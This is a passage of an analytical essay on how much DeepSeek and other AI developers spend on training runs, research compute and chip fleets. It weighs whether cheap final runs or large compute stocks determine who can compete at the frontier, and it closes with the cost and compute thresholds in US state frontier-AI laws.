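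The $66 million cost of buying the cluster explains the gap between the two famous figures. The fleet had 24 times as many chips as the cluster, and buying the cluster cost about 12 times as much as renting it for 57 days. Multiplying 24 by 12 gives 288, which is the ratio between the two figures, apart from rounding.

| Measure | DeepSeek's figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Final-run cost, lost value and electricity | about $3 million | Disclosed chip-hours, estimated chip price, four-year life |
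| Final-run cost, rent | $5.6 million | Disclosed chip-hours, assumed rent |
| Purchase of the training cluster | about $66 million | Disclosed chip count, estimated chip price |
| Research compute spending | no published figure | |
| Compute stock, shared with High-Flyer | $1.6 billion | Estimated chip count and prices |

DeepSeek's figure for the cost of the training run would be $5.6 million whether the company owned 2,048 chips or half a million. An error in the estimate of its fleet therefore doesn't make that figure less credible, and we learn almost nothing about the fleet by confirming the figure.

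The table has no figure for what DeepSeek spent on working out how to build V3. If final training runs took 10–23% of its research compute spending, as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, that spending would have been $24 million to $56 million in a year when V3 was its only large run. But DeepSeek released other models too, and the share it spent on final runs may have been quite different.

### The reaction in January 2025

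The $5.6 million figure was public for a month before it caused a panic. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, according to the release list in its documentation (DeepSeek, 2026). Willison called the training cost "by far the most interesting detail" of V3 and concluded that a model at the level of the 2024 frontier could now be trained for less than $6 million. That conclusion is fair as long as "trained" refers only to the final run.

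Investors drew a much broader conclusion after R1 came out. They sold technology shares because they feared that cheap models would threaten Nvidia and other leading AI companies, CTV News later reported. Nvidia lost a record $600 billion of market value in one day.

Patel and colleagues compared treating the $5.6 million as a total cost to mistaking the cost of one part for the price of the whole product. They also took the rising price of using H100s and H200s as a sign that the new models were increasing demand for chips. Reports like TechSpot's then made the opposite mistake with Patel and colleagues' own $1.6 billion figure, treating the cost of the whole fleet as the cost of a single model.

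### The cost of R1

DeepSeek first disclosed R1's cost in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The supplementary material put the cost at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

The calculation seems to follow the one for V3. HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* gives about 198 hours of training for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and 80 hours for R1. It puts the number of chips at 648, but other reports give 512, which fits the cost better:

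512 × (198 + 80) × $2 ≈ $285,000.

That leaves about $9,000 for other steps. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* mentions only the 80 hours, which would account for just $82,000.

Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated that R1's additional training cost about $1 million, over three times DeepSeek's figure. Epoch AI had to guess how many questions the model worked on at once and how many answers the model generated for each, and warned that the number of questions could easily be half its guess.

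Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek did not disclose how much computing R1 used because the figure would reveal a larger fleet of chips than its public statements suggested. But the run it later disclosed used only a quarter as many chips as V3's. This doesn't establish the size of the fleet, because the reported cost of $294,000 covers only particular training steps.

DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, which it had used for early experiments with smaller models. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed delivering the H800s before American export restrictions took effect. The 10,000 H100s in the SemiAnalysis estimate remain unconfirmed.

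The final runs for V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million, but some readers used the $294,000 for R1 alone, repeating January's mistake with an even smaller number. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with Amodei's projection that building a new model could one day cost $100 billion, and concluded that DeepSeek had refuted it.

### V4 and its chips

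DeepSeek has been less open about its next generation, which it released as a preview in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, has no table of training costs in its introduction, where V3's report had one. The sections on infrastructure and pretraining give no chip count or chip-hours either. They do give the size of the larger model, V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters for each token and learned from 33 trillion tokens. Its pretraining therefore took about

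6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

three times as much as V3's. If DeepSeek trained it as efficiently as V3 and valued the chips at the same rent, pretraining cost about $16 million.

The full run must have cost more, because DeepSeek trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, used reinforcement learning on each, and then trained a single model to imitate them. It also had to return to earlier saved versions when training became unstable, something it says it never had to do with V3.

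The best evidence about V4's chips comes from the model itself. A developer fills a new model with random starting values, and the type of chip affects the pattern of those values. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that traces of the starting values in V4-Pro match the pattern produced by Nvidia's Blackwell-based GB200 or GB300. The same method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. American officials had already alleged that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips, which need a licence for export to China.

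The match is strong evidence that a Blackwell chip created the starting values. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek also trained the model on Blackwells, and it can't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. Unemployment Labs estimates that training V4-Pro on Blackwells would have taken 2,000 to 2,500 chips for two to three months, though anything from 750 to 6,000 chips is possible. It values the chips at about $70,000 each.

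| | V3 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining computation | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips used | 2,048 H800s, disclosed | 2,000–2,500 Blackwells, estimated |
| Rent for pretraining | $5.3 million | about $16 million |
| Purchase of the chips | about $66 million | $140–175 million |

### Plans and money in late 2026

DeepSeek's reported plans are much larger than any of its known training clusters. According to AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), DeepSeek is ordering 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips from Huawei for a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. The order is worth an estimated $2.56 billion, or $16,000 per chip. For now, it is at most a compute commitment.

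DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027.

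DeepSeek can now afford such orders. It relied on High-Flyer's money in its early years, but in October 2026 it raised nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. That is ten times the estimated cost of the servers it shared with High-Flyer in January 2025.

DeepSeek may soon have to disclose more about its spending. It is preparing for a possible share listing, according to sources cited in AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026). MiniMax and Z.ai published their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong, and a similar prospectus from DeepSeek could add that figure to the existing ones for its training runs and its fleet.

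## What each measure shows about competitiveness

DeepSeek's two figures support opposite conclusions about who can compete with the leading developers. Thousands of companies could afford a strong model if it costs $5.6 million, but very few could afford the $1.6 billion of servers that a serious developer may need.

The argument from cheap runs goes like this:

1. The final run of a near-frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars, or at most a few hundred million.
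2. Many companies and investors can raise that much.
3. An entrant can cheaply get the knowledge behind the run from publications, from the leaders' former employees or from the leaders' own models.
4. A developer that releases a near-frontier model is competing at the frontier.
5. The frontier is therefore open to many entrants.

The argument from stock starts from the machines:

1. Experiments, final runs and service to customers all need accelerators, and time spent on one job is lost to the others.
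2. A developer with more machines can therefore test more ideas, train larger models and serve more customers.
3. Machines are scarce, and a large data centre takes about two years to build.
4. Nothing else makes up for having far fewer machines.
5. The developers with the largest stocks therefore stay ahead.

### Getting the leaders' knowledge cheaply

Many companies could afford the few tens of millions of dollars that Anthropic spent to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this is the strongest part of the argument that cheap training runs let new companies compete. But final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. An entrant that also had to repeat the rest of that research would pay about ten times the price of the final runs alone, so the argument depends on entrants being able to avoid most of it.

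MiniMax and Z.ai, the two followers with published accounts, still put 77% and 88% of their research compute spending into work other than final training runs.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of a leader's computing can keep up. A tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A new technique helps the follower catch up only if it benefits the follower more than the leader. If it halves the computing both need for the same work, the leader can still do ten times as much.

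Copying a published or partly published method can be quick. A small academic team knew only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and used roughly half the computation. Several laboratories also had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. One of these models, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what o1 used, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

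But leaders can copy too, and followers that publish their models and methods are easy to copy. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt o1's method within about two weeks of its announcement. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, while the leader worked on the next model.

By one economic estimate, a company's market value rises by 2–3% when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is only a rough measure of technical progress, but this gain from rivals' research seems too small to substitute for ten times the computing power.

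### Training on a leader's outputs

Distillation is the follower's best tool, and it needs little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. MiniMax may have taken about 100 billion tokens from Claude.

The savings from distillation are hard to estimate because they vary widely between tests. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Matching these models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, would have taken several times as much pretraining computation without distillation. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it would have taken at least hundreds of times as much. This difference suggests that distillation can teach a narrow skill with very little computation without making the model equally good at everything.

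Broader evidence suggests smaller savings. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a factor of six. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing the two models' answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from examples like these that distillation narrows the computing gap several-fold, but less than tenfold.

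The student also has to be large enough. The next table gives scores for R1 and some of the models distilled from it. AIME is another mathematics competition. The sizes include only the parameters used for each token.

| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
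| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gets most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of R1's score on the other two tests. A buyer who saw only the MATH scores would think it was nearly as good as R1.

Leaders can also cut off followers' access by keeping their best models private or selling them only to chosen customers. A model learns some kinds of reasoning mainly through its own trial and error, so a follower still has to pay for reinforcement learning.

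A rough calculation turns the computing gap into a delay:

delay in years = ln(gap in computing) ÷ ln(yearly growth of the leader's computing)

A follower's gap in computing power implies a delay, if capability depends only on computing power and the follower's stock grows as fast as the leader's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power is 20 months behind. If distillation cuts the computing the follower needs by a factor of four, the remaining gap is a factor of 2.5 and the delay is 8 months. If distillation only halves the computing needed, the delay is 14 months.

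The delay could grow. Export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, while American companies are building data centres with millions of accelerators. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. A leading developer can also run more copies of the best models to speed up its research, which would put it further ahead even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

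### Whether an old model counts

The argument from cheap runs is still defensible if a few months' delay doesn't matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good test of whether it does. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks. V4-Pro scores 149.7 on it, almost the same as GPT-5's 150.0. DeepSeek released it eight and a half months after GPT-5, and V4-Pro's pretraining used about a seventh of the computation that Epoch AI tentatively estimates for GPT-5.

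DeepSeek matched GPT-5 at a low price, as the argument predicts. But the day before, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, the gap between the two April models equals about ten months of progress.

For many customers, a cheap model at last year's level is the better purchase. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers, are Chinese. OpenRouter isn't representative, since most people who use Claude don't go through it, but the customers who chose these models could have used newer American ones. A company that wants help with its hardest research problems would choose a newer model. The cheap run shows that many firms can reach last year's frontier and sell models at that level, but not that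 they can reach this year's frontier.

### What could replace a large stock

There is good evidence for the claim in the argument from stock that the three uses compete for machines. Axios' *AI's compute wars* described how Anthropic ran short of capacity in spring 2026. Paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, and Anthropic scheduled its training around the hours of peak demand. When it capped usage during those hours, OpenAI announced it would double its own limits.

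The weaker claim is that nothing can make up for having fewer machines. This is false if a developer's "stock" means only the machines it owns, because Anthropic reached the frontier while owning almost none of its hardware. But renting is no objection if the stock includes every machine the developer can use, since a rented chip works for only one developer at a time. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, SpaceX's own laboratory lost the computing power that Anthropic gained. Renting also favours whoever signs first or pays most. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned that Anthropic might have to settle for lower-quality computing because OpenAI was securing the best supply.

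Borrowing against future payments lets a developer obtain machines it couldn't buy with its own cash. Epoch AI notes that investors arranged much of the nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's buildout before its revenue jumped in 2026. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to repeat their part of the deal on a much larger scale, with over 20 gigawatts for frontier laboratories by 2028. Such borrowing weakens the argument when it is applied to a developer that lenders trust, but not when it is applied to a newcomer without revenue or guarantors. Loans also don't reduce the time it takes to build a data centre.

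Better algorithms are a more serious challenge. A laboratory that is short of chips has a strong reason to look for savings, and it can risk an unusual method because its runs are small. DeepSeek found a way to cut the memory needed for each answer and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computation. Large stocks don't guarantee good models either. Grok 4 used an estimated 7.6 times as much training computation as GPT-5, which came out a month later, but it scores 147.1 on the index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. The margins of error overlap, but a developer that used so much more computation should have had a clear lead.

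The usual reply is that leaders are at least as likely as other developers to find the better algorithm. They can test more ideas, including those whose benefits only become clear at large sizes. For example, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saves more computation in larger training runs. Leaders can also hire the people they want. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed modern transformer models, the laws that predict how models improve with size, and the first reasoning models.

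If a small laboratory discovers a better algorithm, a leader can apply it with ten times as many machines once the method is known. The small laboratory would need a year or two to build a comparable stock, even if investors gave it the money at once. It could keep its lead longer by keeping the method secret, but it would have to avoid publishing and retain its staff. A better algorithm is therefore most valuable to a developer that already has many chips. The case of Grok 4 suggests that, among such developers, a better algorithm may matter more than the exact number of chips.

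Finally, a company may use much of its computing power for things other than developing models. Google DeepMind could probably use only about a third of Google's computing power at the end of 2025. Serving customers also takes computing power. In 2025, research used about half of OpenAI's computing power and 60% of Anthropic's. Applying these shares to their stocks at the end of that year gives roughly 870,000 and 710,000 H100-equivalents for research. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is therefore 22% in computing power for research, compared with 46% in total stock.

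A parent company can move some of these machines to its laboratory in an emergency, which an independent rival can't do. But Google has contracts with cloud customers, and Meta would lose advertising revenue if it took chips from its recommender systems. The serving machines also earn money for future research. Still, because these machines are busy, there is good reason to compare developers by the computing power their researchers can use rather than by what their parent companies own.

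A weaker version of the argument from stock is sound. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power is unlikely to get ahead of them and stay there, but small differences in stock don't determine which of the leaders is ahead.

### Two rankings of five developers

If the stock of computing power mattered a great deal, the developers with the most of it should have had the best models soon afterwards. The next table compares each developer's estimated stock in December 2025 with the best score its models had reached by the end of April 2026. The last column converts each developer's gap from the top score into time, at a rate of 14 points a year.

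| Developer | H100-equivalents | Best model | Index score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | 4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 |

The order is the same except that Google DeepMind and Anthropic change places. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. With n developers, and d for the difference between each one's two ranks, it is

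1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9.

There are 120 possible rankings of five developers, and five of these match the ranking by stock at least this closely. If stock were unrelated to capability, the chance of a match this close would be 4%.

That result is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the choice of index. Stanford HAI reports ratings from Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI (now SpaceXAI) 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Across the four, the rank correlation between rating and stock of computing power is −0.8. OpenAI has the most computing power and came last, but Anthropic's 22-point lead means it would win only about 53% of the votes between the two.

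The index scores are also close. The 90% intervals of the top four models all overlap, so their true order could be quite different. The intervals for several of the stocks of computing power overlap too. The choice of date affects the gaps more than the order. In June 2026, Anthropic almost closed its gap with OpenAI's April model by releasing Claude Fable 5, which scores 161.0.

Even a perfect match between computing stock and capability would not prove that the stock produces the capability. Capability may come first, because a good model attracts customers and investors, whose money the developer can spend on chips. Both may also result from something else, such as skilful management. The table covers only the five developers with the most computing power, so it leaves out any that did well with less.

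The pattern no longer holds if one of those other developers is added. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, scores 150.7, ahead of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 Beta. Z.ai's reported computing bill for the first half of 2025 would have been enough to rent about 26,000 H100-equivalents at $1.70 an hour, or 4% of SpaceXAI's stock at the end of that year. Z.ai's stock had probably grown by then, but it is very unlikely to have grown the 24-fold needed to match SpaceXAI's. Models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek also outscored Grok in April 2026. The check is consistent with a very large stock helping a developer lead, but five cases are far too few to show how much it helps.

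### Four abilities

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "compete", which can refer to at least four different abilities.

To match a known model once, a developer needs a method, a set of machines for a few months and enough money for the run. The best measure of this ability is the cost of the final run, priced at a realistic rent. One such figure is the estimated $16 million for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining. Final-run cost is somewhat too low, because even a copyist has failed runs and has to build the environments in which a model practises tasks. The size of the developer's whole fleet does not matter here, as long as the developer can rent enough machines.

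Advancing the frontier means finding something that nobody has shown to work, and most of the cost is in the attempts. Research compute spending is the best measure of competitiveness because it includes the failed attempts. Final-run cost can even fall while research spending rises, as it did when OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's while its research budget was growing. Comparisons between years should adjust for the price of renting a chip for an hour, because the same budget buys fewer experiments when that price is high.

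To stay at the frontier, a developer has to release leading models in quick succession. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. OpenAI released four successive Pro models between October 2025 and April 2026, with scores of 150.5, 154.7, 157.9 and 161.3. A developer with that schedule must be running experiments for one model while it trains another and serves a third. Compute stock is the best measure of its capacity to do so, as long as the estimate includes rented machines and leaves out those that other businesses use. Estimates from two or three dates are more useful than one, because a stock that isn't growing will soon be small compared with competitors' stocks.

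How many users a developer can serve depends on how much of its compute stock is free for inference at the busiest hour. OpenAI served around one billion people in 2025. If half of its year-end stock ran inference, each H100-equivalent served about 1,150 people. That many people could share a chip because most sent only a few short requests a day. A programmer whose AI agents work for hours uses far more compute, which helps explain how Anthropic could run short with fewer customers. Chips also differ in memory, so a developer with more H100-equivalents may still serve fewer people.

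A company often has one of these abilities without the others. A newcomer can train a model that matches an older one but be unable to serve it to millions of users. A cloud company can serve that many users with an open model that another developer trained. SpaceX can earn billions from computing even as its own laboratory falls behind.

### How revenue pays for the next stock

Serving users takes machines away from research now, but the revenue helps pay for more machines later. In 2025, Anthropic had about $1.8 billion of revenue left after paying to serve its customers. Its research computing cost $4.1 billion, so investors had to cover at least $2.3 billion. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue covered the company's whole compute bill and left $6.0 billion for staff, other costs and future growth.

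Leases multiply what this money can do. Suppose a developer promises to pay $1 billion a year for five years, and a lender charges 6% interest. The lender can advance

$1 billion × (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ÷ 0.06 ≈ $4.2 billion,

which the rent repays by the end of the lease. At about $15,000 per H100-equivalent, as in Anthropic's TPU deal, $4.2 billion buys some 280,000 of them. Buildings and electricity cost extra. But the developer gets four times as much hardware at the start as its first year's rent would buy.

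Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the company committed a tenth of the increase to leases of this kind, it could finance $16 billion of chips. Its revenue at the end of 2025 would have been a poor predictor of its 2026 commitments, but its revenue growth explains why suppliers agreed to them. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February.

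Buying too much computing is risky because the payments are fixed while revenue depends on demand. According to Axios, Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against this, since a company that bought too much could go bankrupt if demand fell short. A company that buys too little loses customers to rivals, along with some of the revenue it would use to pay for its next order. Amodei has indicated that he would rather lose some customers for a while than risk buying too much.

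Developers with rich parent companies depend less on this cycle. Meta can pay for its laboratory's chips out of advertising, and Google could do so even if nobody paid for Gemini. An independent laboratory without much revenue has to raise money from investors again for each new generation of machines. For these companies, the parent's profits or investors' willingness to keep funding them predict their next stock of computing power better than AI sales do.

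### Legal thresholds

Laws on frontier developers can also measure either a model or a company, and the newest ones measure both. California's law, in force since January 2026, places the heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets the same two thresholds from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted them too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These laws would miss DeepSeek if V4-Pro is its largest model, since that model's pretraining used only about a tenth of 10²⁶ operations. They would put only lighter duties on a laboratory that had billions from investors but few sales. According to JD Supra, New York originally planned to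 cover developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, but an amendment replaced this test with the revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have missed a cheap model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whatever its developer spent on research. A cost test also depends on what counts as training, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that counting only the final run would let developers leave out much of their work. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggest covering any company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.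 That would include the laboratory with few sales, but would probably miss MiniMax and Z.ai on their 2025 figures. California's legislature expected such gaps. It acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it required a state department to review the definitions every year.
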